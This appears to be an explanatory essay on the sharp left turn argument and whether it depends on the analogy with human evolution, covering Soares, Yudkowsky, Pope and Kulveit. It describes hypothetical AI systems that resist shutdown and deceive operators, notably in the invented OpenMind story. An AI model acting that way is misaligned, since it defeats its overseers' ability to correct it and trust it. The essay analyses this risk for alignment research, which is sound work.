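# Does the Sharp Left Turn Argument Depend on the Evolution Analogy?

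## What does the sharp left turn argument say?

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in which an AI system's abilities extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Alignment here means, roughly, that the system aims at what its developers wanted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the argument for expecting this transition in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion shortly before in *AGI Ruin* (2022), as item 21 in a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

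Both writers explain the idea by comparing AI with humans. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to spread their genes, and their descendants built Moon rockets and invented contraception. Critics answer that human history is a poor guide to AI. Whether the argument needs the comparison depends on exactly what it claims, which depends on what a few terms mean.

### The terms

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, including forming true beliefs and making plans that work. Alignment is the degree to which the system aims at what its developers intended. Either can be high while the other is low. If developers want a chess program to win, a weak program that tries to win is well aligned, but a strong one that tries to make the game last as long as possible is not.

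Soares and Yudkowsky set a fairly modest standard for alignment. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for proof of safety or an exact match with human values. Soares adopts the same threshold. He names two tasks that stand in the way of meeting even this standard: directing a very capable AI at an objective of one's choosing, and making it corrigible, which means that it has little unwanted impact and accepts correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky combines the two in a puzzle, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying at that level takes great capability. If the AI produces strawberries rather than something else, the developers have managed to direct it, and if it then stops, it is corrigible.

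Developers build most current AI systems from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. They set these numbers with a training method called gradient descent. They choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run the network on some training examples. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each round replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η sets the step size. Training repeats this round many times.

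L covers only the situations that the developers put into training, so what the network does anywhere else is a by-product. A network generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call the change from the training situations to the new ones a distribution shift. The by-product is often good. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones, since every method of driving a red car also works on a blue one.

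A program can score well in training by learning the wrong feature, as a medical example in Soares's follow-up post shows. Suppose a developer wants a program to recognise collapsed lungs, and many of the training images come from patients whom doctors have already treated with a chest drain. The drain is easier to detect than the collapse. A program that learns to look for drains will score well in training but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If every collapsed lung in the training images comes with a drain, a drain-finder and a collapse-finder have the same loss, so gradient descent has no basis for favouring the collapse-finder.

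Inclusive genetic fitness, a term from biology, measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Soares and Yudkowsky treat it as the objective of natural selection, just as a low loss is the objective of gradient descent. "Objective" here means only that genes which raise inclusive genetic fitness tend to become more common.

### The argument as three claims

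Soares says that he is summarising his position flatly instead of arguing for it in full. The summary comes to three claims:

1. At some point an AI's capabilities become general. They generalize so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world.
2. Its alignment does not follow. The qualities that made the system look safe in training fail to generalize along with the skills.
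3. The transition breaks earlier safety training, including training to accept limits and shutdown.

The MIRI writers use "general" to describe an intelligence that can solve problems it was not selected or trained to solve. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although no selection pressure ever favoured brains for solving such problems. Soares likewise expects an AI to reach its most skilled feats without explicit training for them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that matters must be general in this way because developers cannot let it fail a million times at inventing a radically new technology, so it has to use abilities it acquired on cheaper and safer problems.

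An AI that mastered biology and aimed at what its makers intended would be good to have. The argument is that general capabilities become dangerous because alignment stays behind, and Yudkowsky's item 21 gives the main reason. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions come out wrong, the loss goes up, and gradient descent corrects the belief. It corrects bad methods of forming beliefs in the same way. Since there is only one real world, these corrections all push in the same direction. Yudkowsky thinks goals are different because a system can consistently pursue any of an unlimited number of them. If a system's goal fits the loss on the training cases but departs from the developers' intention elsewhere, none of its predictions fail and gradient descent does not correct the goal. The drain-finder is a small example of this. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize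 further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", and he expects this under both natural selection and gradient descent.

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot avoid this problem by training the system in the dangerous situations too. Such training works by letting a system make mistakes and then correcting them, and nobody can let a system make the mistake of killing its operators. Developers therefore have to train for alignment while the system is too weak to do great harm, and hope that the result holds when it is strong. He counts the growth in intelligence as a drastic distribution shift in its own right, because a more intelligent system has new options in the world and probably new ways of thinking.

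Yudkowsky and Soares each give a reason why safety training might break. Yudkowsky thinks that fast gains in capability are likely and that a sharp gain could upset many of the assumptions behind a system's alignment at about the same time, leaving its developers with many new problems. Soares adds that an AI that plans well will usually find that being switched off gets in the way of its goal, whatever that goal is, so its growing skill works against any training that taught it to let people switch it off.

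*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument differently. Its first claim is also that capabilities generalize far, but it treats as optional the claims that skills in different domains all generalize at the same time and that this happens in a sudden jump. Either would make matters worse. A jump could come from what the paper calls an overhang, a large unused resource that produces a sudden gain once something makes it usable. For example, an AI with many well-developed skills but little understanding of its own situation might become much more effective on gaining that understanding.

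Their second claim is that alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems stop working during the transition. This roughly matches Soares's second and third claims, though they phrase it in terms of methods. Their third claim, which has no numbered counterpart in Soares's summary, is that people cannot prevent the transition or align the system as it happens, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress fast enough. Adding this claim improves the argument, because if engineers could reliably spot and repair a misaligned AI, a gap between its skills and its aims would be a serious fault but not a catastrophe. Soares does write that a solution must either keep the system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards, but he largely takes for granted that neither will happen by default.

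One of the four later judged that a broader, more widely shared account of AI risk needs only the far-reaching capabilities, the human failure to intervene, and perhaps a weak form of the claim about techniques. So a person can doubt the sharp left turn and still think advanced AI is very dangerous.

### OpenMind

Soares illustrates the argument with an invented developer called OpenMind, which trains several AI systems in video games and simulated environments. The systems learn to pursue an objective that the operators described in English. They also learn to let characters the operators have designated remove them from play, which the company takes as a sign that they will accept shutdown. Other techniques stop them from strip-mining in Minecraft, which the company takes as evidence that they will keep their impact low. They learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others.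 The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that the people at MIRI had been worrying over nothing.

Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained its systems not to convince themselves that bad situations were unlikely. That training generalizes well, but the shutdown training does not, and the system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

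Both results come from the same company using similar methods, so the difference must lie in what the training taught. Wishful thinking is a handicap for nearly any goal in nearly any environment, so a system that has stopped doing it will have reason to keep avoiding it. The same is not true of leaving a game when a certain character asks. The system loses little by leaving, and the training would reward it equally whether it had learned to defer to the people in charge or only to leave when that character appears. Outside the game, these two lessons lead to different behavior. A system that has learned only to leave when the character appears will have no general reason to accept shutdown and, once it can make long plans, will have a good reason to resist.

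The story is an illustration and proves nothing, since Soares stipulates the ending. A critic can tell it with an ending in which the shutdown training did teach deference. OpenMind would see the same good results in either case, so Soares expects AI systems to keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, and he thinks this will create a false sense of security. He compares this to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. Greatly enhancing the intelligence of both, he argues, would hardly make the chimpanzees more likely to give up their hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of their genes.

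Soares himself raises the objection that no evidence could count against his view. He replies that he is naming in advance some results that he would not find reassuring, and he mentions two things that could change his mind: a technical understanding of how intelligence works, and seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say exactly what those thresholds are. He also admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence that people already have. If success with today's systems is such weak evidence against a sharp left turn, the case has to rest on theory and on whatever precedents there are, and it then depends heavily on the human precedent.

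### Two readings of "generalize further"

The phrase "capabilities generalize further than alignment" could mean two things. The first is that the skills a system already has work in a wider range of environments than its good values do. On that reading, an AI that was truly honest and truly good at physics would, in strange enough surroundings, stop being honest but still be good at physics. The second is that training an AI with human feedback on many different tasks reliably produces general skill but does not reliably produce the goal its developers intended. On that reading, the AI was never fully honest, and had only picked up some habit or aim that coincided with honesty on the training tasks.

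The argument needs the reading about training. Item 21 concerns which systems a training process is likely to find, and it gives no grounds for thinking that a good aim, once in place, is lost sooner than a skill. Soares's own picture gives no such grounds either. In it, many kinds of training lead a system to the same good methods of thinking but leave its objective as a "free parameter", which can take the value the developers want as easily as any other. An AI with that value would carry it into new situations, and its skill would help it work out what the goal required there. But if Soares is right, nothing in ordinary training sets the parameter. The human comparison also fits this reading, since the taste for good food has survived many changes of surroundings while its link with genetic fitness has weakened.

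Soares expects what he calls patches, reflexes and trained patterns of behaviour to fail, none of which ever amounted to the system's goal. Some of his language does suggest fragile values, as when he writes that alignment "falls apart" and that the system's attempts at self-preservation will defeat the developers' safety measures. But an AI that plans towards some other end has reason to drop a habit that obstructs it, so it is enough for his claim about broken safety training that the training produces such habits.

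So an effective reply to the argument has to show that training can determine the AI's goal, and not only that a benevolent AI would stay benevolent in an unfamiliar world. Soares imagines a critic who tries to do this, modelled on the researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting Hebbar. The critic says that every correction in training carries some information about how to achieve things and some about what to achieve. With a perfect measure of good outcomes, developers could therefore keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all of the system's gains in capability come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, much as a large part of what modern people can do comes from their culture and textbooks and not from their genes. He thinks an AI can pick up skills in this way without becoming any more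 aligned.

This reply is incomplete. If training had already given the system the right goal before the outside gains began, it is not obvious why more knowledge would change that goal. Soares's argument also requires that the goal was still slightly wrong at that stage, or that it rested on concepts that the system's later learning overturned. He believes both, and both are open to dispute. A second imagined critic, based loosely on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, hopes that a little cleverness in exposing bad aims to gradient descent will be enough. Soares concedes that clever ideas might work, but he guesses that developers will need something closer to a real understanding of minds, and he has seen no proposal that would be enough.

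### How sudden the turn has to be

Soares allows that the sharp left turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, the improved version redesigns itself again, and so on. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because humans far outstrip other animals without having the understanding or control of their own minds to redesign themselves this way. He is concerned with intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", however it comes about.

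His post gives no duration either, and the turn could take years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restates the claim without specifying the speed in his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). An AI that can produce new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them will keep creating options for itself that did not exist during training. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. The AI's capabilities still work after the shift because sound methods of inquiry work in any orderly world, but an aim that fitted the old options may fit the new ones badly. Byrnes would bet on a change more gradual than a single training run, with a transition of maybe a couple of years, and he expects people to squander that time.

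The speed of the turn matters mainly because it affects people's chance of fixing alignment failures. A commenter on Soares's post called the sharpness of the turn a major crux, because many alignment proposals seem to rely on help from an AI that is a bit smarter than people but not yet dangerous. A sudden turn would leave little or no time to use such an AI. A gradual turn would allow for this and leave more room for catching mistakes, but people could still see the problem and fail to solve it in time, as Krakovna and colleagues describe. Yudkowsky thinks the time is short in any case. He estimates that two years after the leading developer gains the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

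## What part does human evolution play in the argument?

The argument draws two separate comparisons from human evolution, which people on both sides of the debate often conflate. The first is about ability. Humans became far better than any other animal at things like rocketry, although natural selection never favoured anyone for building rockets. The second is about aims. Humans came to understand genetic fitness but did not adopt it as a goal. Either could have happened without the other. A species might have developed rockets and used them to spread its genes, or it might have invented contraception without ever developing rockets.

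### Ability and aims

The ability comparison supports claim 1, that an AI's capabilities will become general and reach far beyond its training. Soares says humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, and he expects an AI to gain abilities beyond its training in much the same way.

He also uses the comparison to answer a narrower objection, that no small team could threaten the world with an AI because a state or another large body would already have one nearly as good and would use it to keep the small team's system in check. Soares replies that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, measures on which our machines now easily beat any animal. This reply depends on one lineage quickly pulling away from all its rivals, which is more than claim 1 says. If a critic showed that the human rise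 was slow, Soares could no longer use this reply, but he could still use the rocketry example.

The aims comparison supports claim 2, that alignment does not follow when capabilities spread. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of their genes, which they could not reason about. Soares points out that when their descendants became able to reason about genes, they did not start choosing their meals by calculating genetic fitness. They invented condoms instead, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined people who did aim at fitness. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then end their own lives when they themselves became a net burden.

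Soares argues that people became able to understand natural selection's objective without coming to want to pursue it, and that their old drives did not have to decay for this to happen. Clever people, he says, are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of good meals with a calculation about offspring. This contrast connects the two comparisons, because the same minds took the ability to form accurate beliefs much further than natural selection had, but left their drives where they were.

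Neither comparison gives much support to claim 3, that the transition breaks earlier safety training. Natural selection never trained humans to accept limits or shutdown, so human history contains no safety training that could have broken. The closest parallel is contraception, which broke a link between sex and reproduction that had held for our ancestors. Soares supports claim 3 mainly with his separate point about shutdown.

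Critics tend to attack one comparison at a time. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects to the ability comparison, tracing the human jump to the point at which people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects to the aims comparison, denying that humans abandoned fitness. Even if one of these objections is entirely right, it leaves the evidence for the other comparison in place, such as condom use for aims and the Moon landings for ability.

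### Evidence, possibility and illustration

How much such objections matter depends on the role human evolution plays in the argument. An example can raise the probability of a claim, prove that something is possible, or merely illustrate an argument that would be just as good without it.

Learning of an example E multiplies the odds on a claim H by P(E|H) / P(E|not H), the probability of the example if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The human case is therefore strong evidence about AI only if human history would probably have gone differently in a world where AI alignment was easy. If natural selection and gradient descent have little in common, human history could have gone the same way whether or not alignment was easy. The ratio is then close to 1, and we learn almost nothing about AI from the human case.

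A single case also has limited weight, even when it is perfectly relevant. Suppose that every process that produces a general intelligence has the same unknown chance of giving it the wrong aims, and that all values of this chance are equally likely before we see any cases. After one case that went wrong, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure in the next case at two in three. That would be alarming, but Soares goes further. He calls the failure predictable and thinks there is a very large chance that AGI will kill us. He needs something besides the one case to justify that confidence.

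Showing that failure is possible is easier. Evolution selected strongly for reproduction, yet humans use condoms, which is a counterexample to the belief that strong selection for a result always produces a mind that wants that result. One commenter on Soares's later post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) says the comparison was originally meant to make this point. The commenter considers the point obvious but says people do not always accept it without an example. Differences between natural selection and gradient descent matter less here, because the belief is about selection in general. But a proof of possibility cannot show that failure is likely.

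Arguments from human evolution can easily slide from the claim that misalignment is possible to the claim that it is likely. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual inference that alignment does not happen by default because, in the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence, the creature's target differed from the target of the process. If "by default" means "automatically, every time", one counterexample is enough to support this conclusion. If it means "usually, unless someone takes special care", the inference treats the human case as evidence of a tendency, and is open to all the doubts about relying on a single, possibly irrelevant case.

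An illustration helps the reader follow an argument but does not support it. In a 2023 discussion called *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a commenter discusses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. A system trained this way need not have the explicit goal of maximising the reward, or even know what the reward is. The commenter calls evolution a perfectly good example of this, but says that anyone who thinks it carries too much baggage can use other examples or arguments. The program that learned to look for chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could illustrate part of this point.

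### How Soares and Yudkowsky use the human case

Soares uses the human case in more than one way within a single post. He introduces the comparison about aims as "the central analogy", but in his reply about airspeed and cargo he calls humans the one real example we have of intelligence being developed. An analogy may be only an illustration, whereas calling something the one real example implies that people should learn from it. So the post's plainest appeal to evidence concerns ability, and the aims comparison has the weaker label even though it has to support the more surprising claim.

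Soares hardly mentions evolution when he goes on to explain why alignment should fail while capabilities spread. In his argument about the free parameter, he mentions humans only in parentheses, as something the argument explains. He thinks natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight because good methods of thinking are so easy to fall into.

Soares does not defend the human case at length. He lists the replies he usually hears, which are that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend, and that our advantage may simply have been culture. Elsewhere in the post he concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust the training. This weakens the human case as evidence, and Soares says that a fuller argument would have to explain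 why current proposals still do not give him hope.

Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's item 21 beside Soares's passage in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and the two are ordered differently. Yudkowsky begins with his theoretical argument about feedback on beliefs and goals, then brings in hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. He calls his account "the very abstract story" of why hominids reached the Moon while their aims diverged from reproductive fitness.

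He describes this as a pattern in outer optimizers, and he counts gradient descent as one. An outer optimizer is a search process that produces a second process, the inner optimizer, which does its own searching or learning. In the human case, natural selection is the outer optimizer and the brain is the inner one.

On this reading, hominids are one instance of a general pattern, and Yudkowsky could leave them out without removing a step from the argument. They may still add some support, since his account explains the only known case. But Yudkowsky already knew how humans had turned out when he wrote the account, so its fit with their history is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

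By 2023 Soares was using the comparison more lightly. In *AI as a science* he predicts that AIs will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal" in weird and specific ways, and he adds the human case as a comparison in brackets. Natural selection gave people a large and complicated set of tastes, in which ice cream is good frozen and not good melted, rather than a liking for whatever food they judge best for their genes.

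Commenters objected to the comparison even though Soares had put it in brackets. One called it wrong and asked why he would use such a controversial example if he had another. A second said that criticism of the comparison had been growing for more than two years, that MIRI's members had surely seen it, and that none of them had offered a principled defence. That commenter asked Soares to argue for the comparison explicitly or stop using it.

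The commenters who defended the evolution analogy did not agree on its purpose. One treated it as evidence, replying that humans are the only real example of human-level agents and that natural selection is the only process known to produce them. Another said only that selecting for something does not necessarily produce a creature that wants it.

A critic in the same thread reasonably argued that evolution is a useful comparison only for people who know very little about deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. Someone who knew nothing about it would do better to compare it with evolution than with a car or a rock, but a fairly small amount of direct knowledge makes the comparison redundant. The critic likened this to a weather forecast based on the season, which adds little once you have looked out of the window. Another participant doubted that anyone knows enough about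 neural networks yet for this to be true.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", opens with two characters, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what the apes will become.

Readers have disagreed about how much the book's argument depends on the comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* treats it as the authors' main argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. AI Frontiers, in its *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, calls it a cautionary tale. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, restates the core argument as the claim that a mind's origin, whether in evolution or in data training,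 is a poor guide to its desires once its circumstances change. Here evolution is one instance of a principle, much as it is in Yudkowsky's item 21.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the comparison most carefully in the book's online supplement, where they answer readers' questions. One question is whether humans are aligned with natural selection after all, since many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, they answer that sperm banks have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. They also imagine a harmless treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect most parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, which would show that parents love their children rather than their genes.

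The authors write that if AIs come to care about kindness in roughly the way that people care about genetic fitness, those AIs will eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to fitness. The human case shows what such a failure would look like, but it doesn't show that AIs will relate to kindness as we relate to fitness. The authors need some other reason to believe that.

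*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* discusses the limits of the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent. Both are blind, in that they adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour meets a requirement. But natural selection has to fit everything it learns into about 3 billion DNA bases, which at two bits each hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, and the authors say it learns more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection puts into genes over a thousand generations.

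They think this difference matters for kindness. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and because the genome had so little room, the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them real ones. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate conversational habits, so it can produce friendly behaviour without making the AI a real friend. *Human Values Are Contingent* adds that empathy probably grew out of a shortcut in which early humans predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that an AI that does not start with a humanlike brain cannot do the same.

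Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the similarity between evolution and AI training that AIs are unlikely to pursue the goals we intend, just as humans don't pursue genetic fitness, and from the differences that AIs are unlikely to become kind as humans did. These arguments are consistent, because in their view a mind's values depend on the details of the process that produced it, and both our indifference to fitness and our kindness are by-products of such details. But one of those differences, that training can write far more into a mind than a genome can hold, might also make it possible to specify the intended goal far more exactly.

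The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he reviews the book's central argument. He calls natural selection one of the authors' favourite reference points, and notes that it could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness because no human had the concept until recently. An AI that learns from human writing will probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training.

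Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often count its misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting its good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easy. He says they may use the bad cases purely as illustrations, but if they treat those cases as evidence, they should treat the good ones as evidence too. By the same reasoning, if our indifference to genetic fitness is evidence about AI training, so are the results that breeders have achieved with animals. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection.

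Neither Soares's posts nor these supplement pages state plainly whether the case needs evolution, but two remarks in the supplement come close. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against generic biological analogies, such as ranking a chatbot with lizards or small mammals, and say that specific, narrow ones can help build intuition if used with care. Illustrations build intuition, though the footnote is not about their own use of natural selection. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they write that "many different lines of evidence" suggest that it is hard to make AIs robustly want the right things, so they evidently do not think their case rests on evolution alone. But human evolution is one of those lines of evidence. In the passage before that remark, they imagine natural selection as an engineer who wanted a species that reliably pursued one outcome, and they treat the great variety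 of human values as a bad sign for anyone with a similar ambition for AI.

### Taking the human case away

The authors use the comparison with human evolution in several ways, so the practical test is to remove it and see what still supports each claim. The test excludes every inference from how natural selection produced humans to how training will produce AI. It still allows facts about neural networks, experiments on AI models, and arguments about what any good planner has reason to do. It also allows the fact that people can do physics, which shows that general intelligence is possible but not how an AI would acquire it.

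Comparisons with within-lifetime learning, meaning what one brain learns between birth and death, also pass the test. They concern a different process from evolution and have to be judged separately. Some people who reject the evolutionary comparison accept the comparison with within-lifetime learning. One commenter on *AI as a science* finds Soares's prediction about weird correlates plausible because of how a human brain learns, without relying on evolution.

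The ability comparison and the aims comparison have to be removed separately. Without the ability comparison, claim 1 needs another reason to expect skills to spread far beyond training, and the reply about airspeed needs another reason to expect a sudden lead. Without the aims comparison, claim 2 needs a reason to think that training will usually miss the intended goal, which is harder to show than that it can miss.

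An argument can depend on the evolution analogy without mentioning evolution. Yudkowsky's point about feedback would still make sense without the sentence on hominids, but a reader might find it convincing only because they already have the human case in mind. The fair test is whether someone who knew how neural networks learn, but had never heard how humans evolved, would still expect a large gap between capabilities and alignment.

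## Was it culture that made humans so capable?

Human history supports claim 1 only if whatever made humans so much more capable than other animals could also happen in an AI. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it would not. He attributes the human lead to culture, and thinks AI training has no comparable gain left to unlock.

In response to the prize, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. He argues that no one knows the history well enough to draw Pope's conclusion, and he doesn't offer a rival history.

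### How learning could pile up

Pope compares learning, which changes a brain all the time, with natural selection, which changes a species only once per generation, as some genes become slightly more common. In most animals, he says, the members of a generation learn a great deal, but all of that learning is lost when they die. The next generation inherits a slightly different mix of genes and starts learning from scratch.

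Humans go through the same cycle, except that each generation passes on some of its knowledge before it dies. Children learn from better material than their parents had, add something to it, and pass on the result. Pope compares this with knowledge distillation, a machine learning method in which one network learns from another's outputs. Researchers who study human evolution use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and techniques that people improve as they pass them on.

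Pope thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, which made little difference while what people learned was lost when they died. Once a useful part of that learning survived, the same brains could build up knowledge across generations. On this account, humans became so much more capable than other apes because they stopped losing most of what they learned, though someone comparing the two might conclude that a new kind of mind had appeared. In the terms of the sharp left turn debate, the lost learning was an overhang that culture released.

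Pope explains the breadth of human skill in the same way. Soares's rocketry example suggests that natural selection gave humans a general ability that also worked on rockets. Pope answers that rocketry became possible because people spent many generations widening the range of things they could learn from, partly through science. If he is right, human history gives no reason to expect an AI's skills to spread suddenly into a new field without new data from that field.

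### The arithmetic

Pope backs this up with an estimate. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, an update being one small change in what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 = 1,261,440,000

or about 1.26 billion updates per person per generation. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the lasting culture, which leaves about 126,000 updates. Natural selection makes one update in the same period. Culture therefore moves about 126,000 times faster, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

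The inputs are assumptions. Pope calls two updates per second conservative but cites no measurement, and he picks one part in 10,000 to show that even a small fraction would be enough. He also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection, though he suspects that the brain's updates are worth more, in which case his figure is too low.

But updates can carry different amounts of information, so the full comparison is N × f × b / s, where N is the number of brain updates per generation, f is the fraction that survives, b is the useful information in one brain update, and s is the useful information that selection adds in a generation. Pope's estimate assumes that b equals s, but b could be larger or smaller. A brain may use a thousand updates to learn something that a single step of selection could never encode, such as the way to a particular waterhole. On the other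 hand, much learning repeats what others already know. A million children learning to walk make a vast number of updates but add nothing to shared knowledge. Selection also acts on a whole population and on many genes at once, so counting one generation as a single update may underestimate the information it adds.

Even if Pope's estimate is far off, culture would still be much faster than selection. If only one part in ten million of what people learn survived, culture would run 126 times as fast. But the formula applies to any animal that learns, which is a difficulty for Pope. A species that kept even that fraction of its learning should have a culture that changes about a hundred times as fast as its genes. If some animals do keep a little of what they learn, the difference in speed cannot fully explain why only humans took off.

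### Why Pope expects no repeat in AI

Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to bring about a sharp left turn for the same reasons as the human one. The developer would have to:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own measure of success makes no mention of what people want.
2. Give this inner optimizer roughly a billion times more optimization power (capacity for searching and learning) than the outer one.
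3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimizer.

All of these have counterparts in human evolution. The brain learns from its own reward signals and prediction errors, neither of which is defined in terms of genetic fitness. It makes around a billion updates for every update natural selection makes. When a person learns habits that are bad for their genes, natural selection does not correct them during that person's life. Pope applies the same picture to human values, which is a separate dispute.

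He thinks no sane developer would set up training like this, even one who cared only about capabilities. He imagines a car company called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may worry about fires in their own cars, but they can't learn anything about fuel tanks from EVO-Inc.

Pope argues that AI training has no such overhang because of how developers allocate their compute, the total amount of computation they use. The equivalent of natural selection would be to train millions of tiny models, delete each one, and change the design slightly after each round. Developers instead use small models to choose the settings, then put most of their compute into one large model. OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope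 doubts that OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute in total as the final training run.

Researchers have tried two-level training, and Pope points out that the results were modest. One method, Model Agnostic Meta Learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than outside it. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop's work and got about the same performance.

Developers do discard the compute used on earlier models, since they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that there is little to recover, because each leading model uses several times more compute than the one before. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth of the newest model's compute. Reusing all of it would be like making the newest run 11 percent larger. Even if compute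 only doubled each time, perfect reuse would at most double the newest model's compute. By comparison, Pope's figures put the human overhang at around a billionfold.

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, whether as evidence or as an illustration. He thinks very fast progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data, but he wants people to study those processes directly.

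In this conditional, the premise about AI depends on the premise about history, because nobody can check whether AI training lacks the mechanism that made humans so capable without knowing what that mechanism was.

### Kulveit's objections

Kulveit describes Pope's reading of evolutionary history as somewhere between speculative and wrong. His most direct objection is that animals have many ways besides genes to pass information to their young. Parents teach and the young imitate them. Mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and pass on useful microbes. Chemical marks on DNA can carry some effects of experience into the next generation, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit says that because passing on information is so useful, ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. He finds it surprising that it could still offer an enormous untapped gain when so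 many species were already able to do it.

Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause of the human rise from what humans are like now. Children absorb knowledge far better than young chimpanzees do, but this talent could be a result of culture rather than the cause of that rise, because genes have been adapting to a world full of culture for around ten thousand generations. He compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but nobody thinks that their wild ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness that something suddenly released.

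He suggests that culture was a new kind of evolution. People copy ideas and techniques from one another. When each copy leads on average to more than one further copy (R > 1, in epidemiologists' notation), the idea or technique spreads, and better variants displace worse ones. This amounts to a search for useful ideas that runs in many brains at once, goes faster than genetic evolution and does not stop when any one person dies. Such a search could have found fire, language and trade. Pope's account requires a wider channel between parent and child, but this kind of search could begin without one.

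Kulveit shows why this matters with a toy example, a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. The string is only 16 bytes, about as long as a few short words, so any animal that can imitate at all has enough capacity to pass it on. But these animals don't have the string, which is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Once someone stumbles on it, if parents teach it to their children, the odds of meeting a spell-caster grow by half in each generation. Spell-casters would then go from one in 10,000 of the population to half of it in about 23 generations, or under 500 years.

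A jump of this kind comes from a discovery, and a species could be one small step away from it without showing any sign. Kulveit says nobody knows whether human history was more like finding a string, widening a channel or something else, so the IF in Pope's conditional has not been established. He agrees with Pope that people should not draw strong conclusions about AI from human evolution, including about sudden jumps.

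### What other animals pass on

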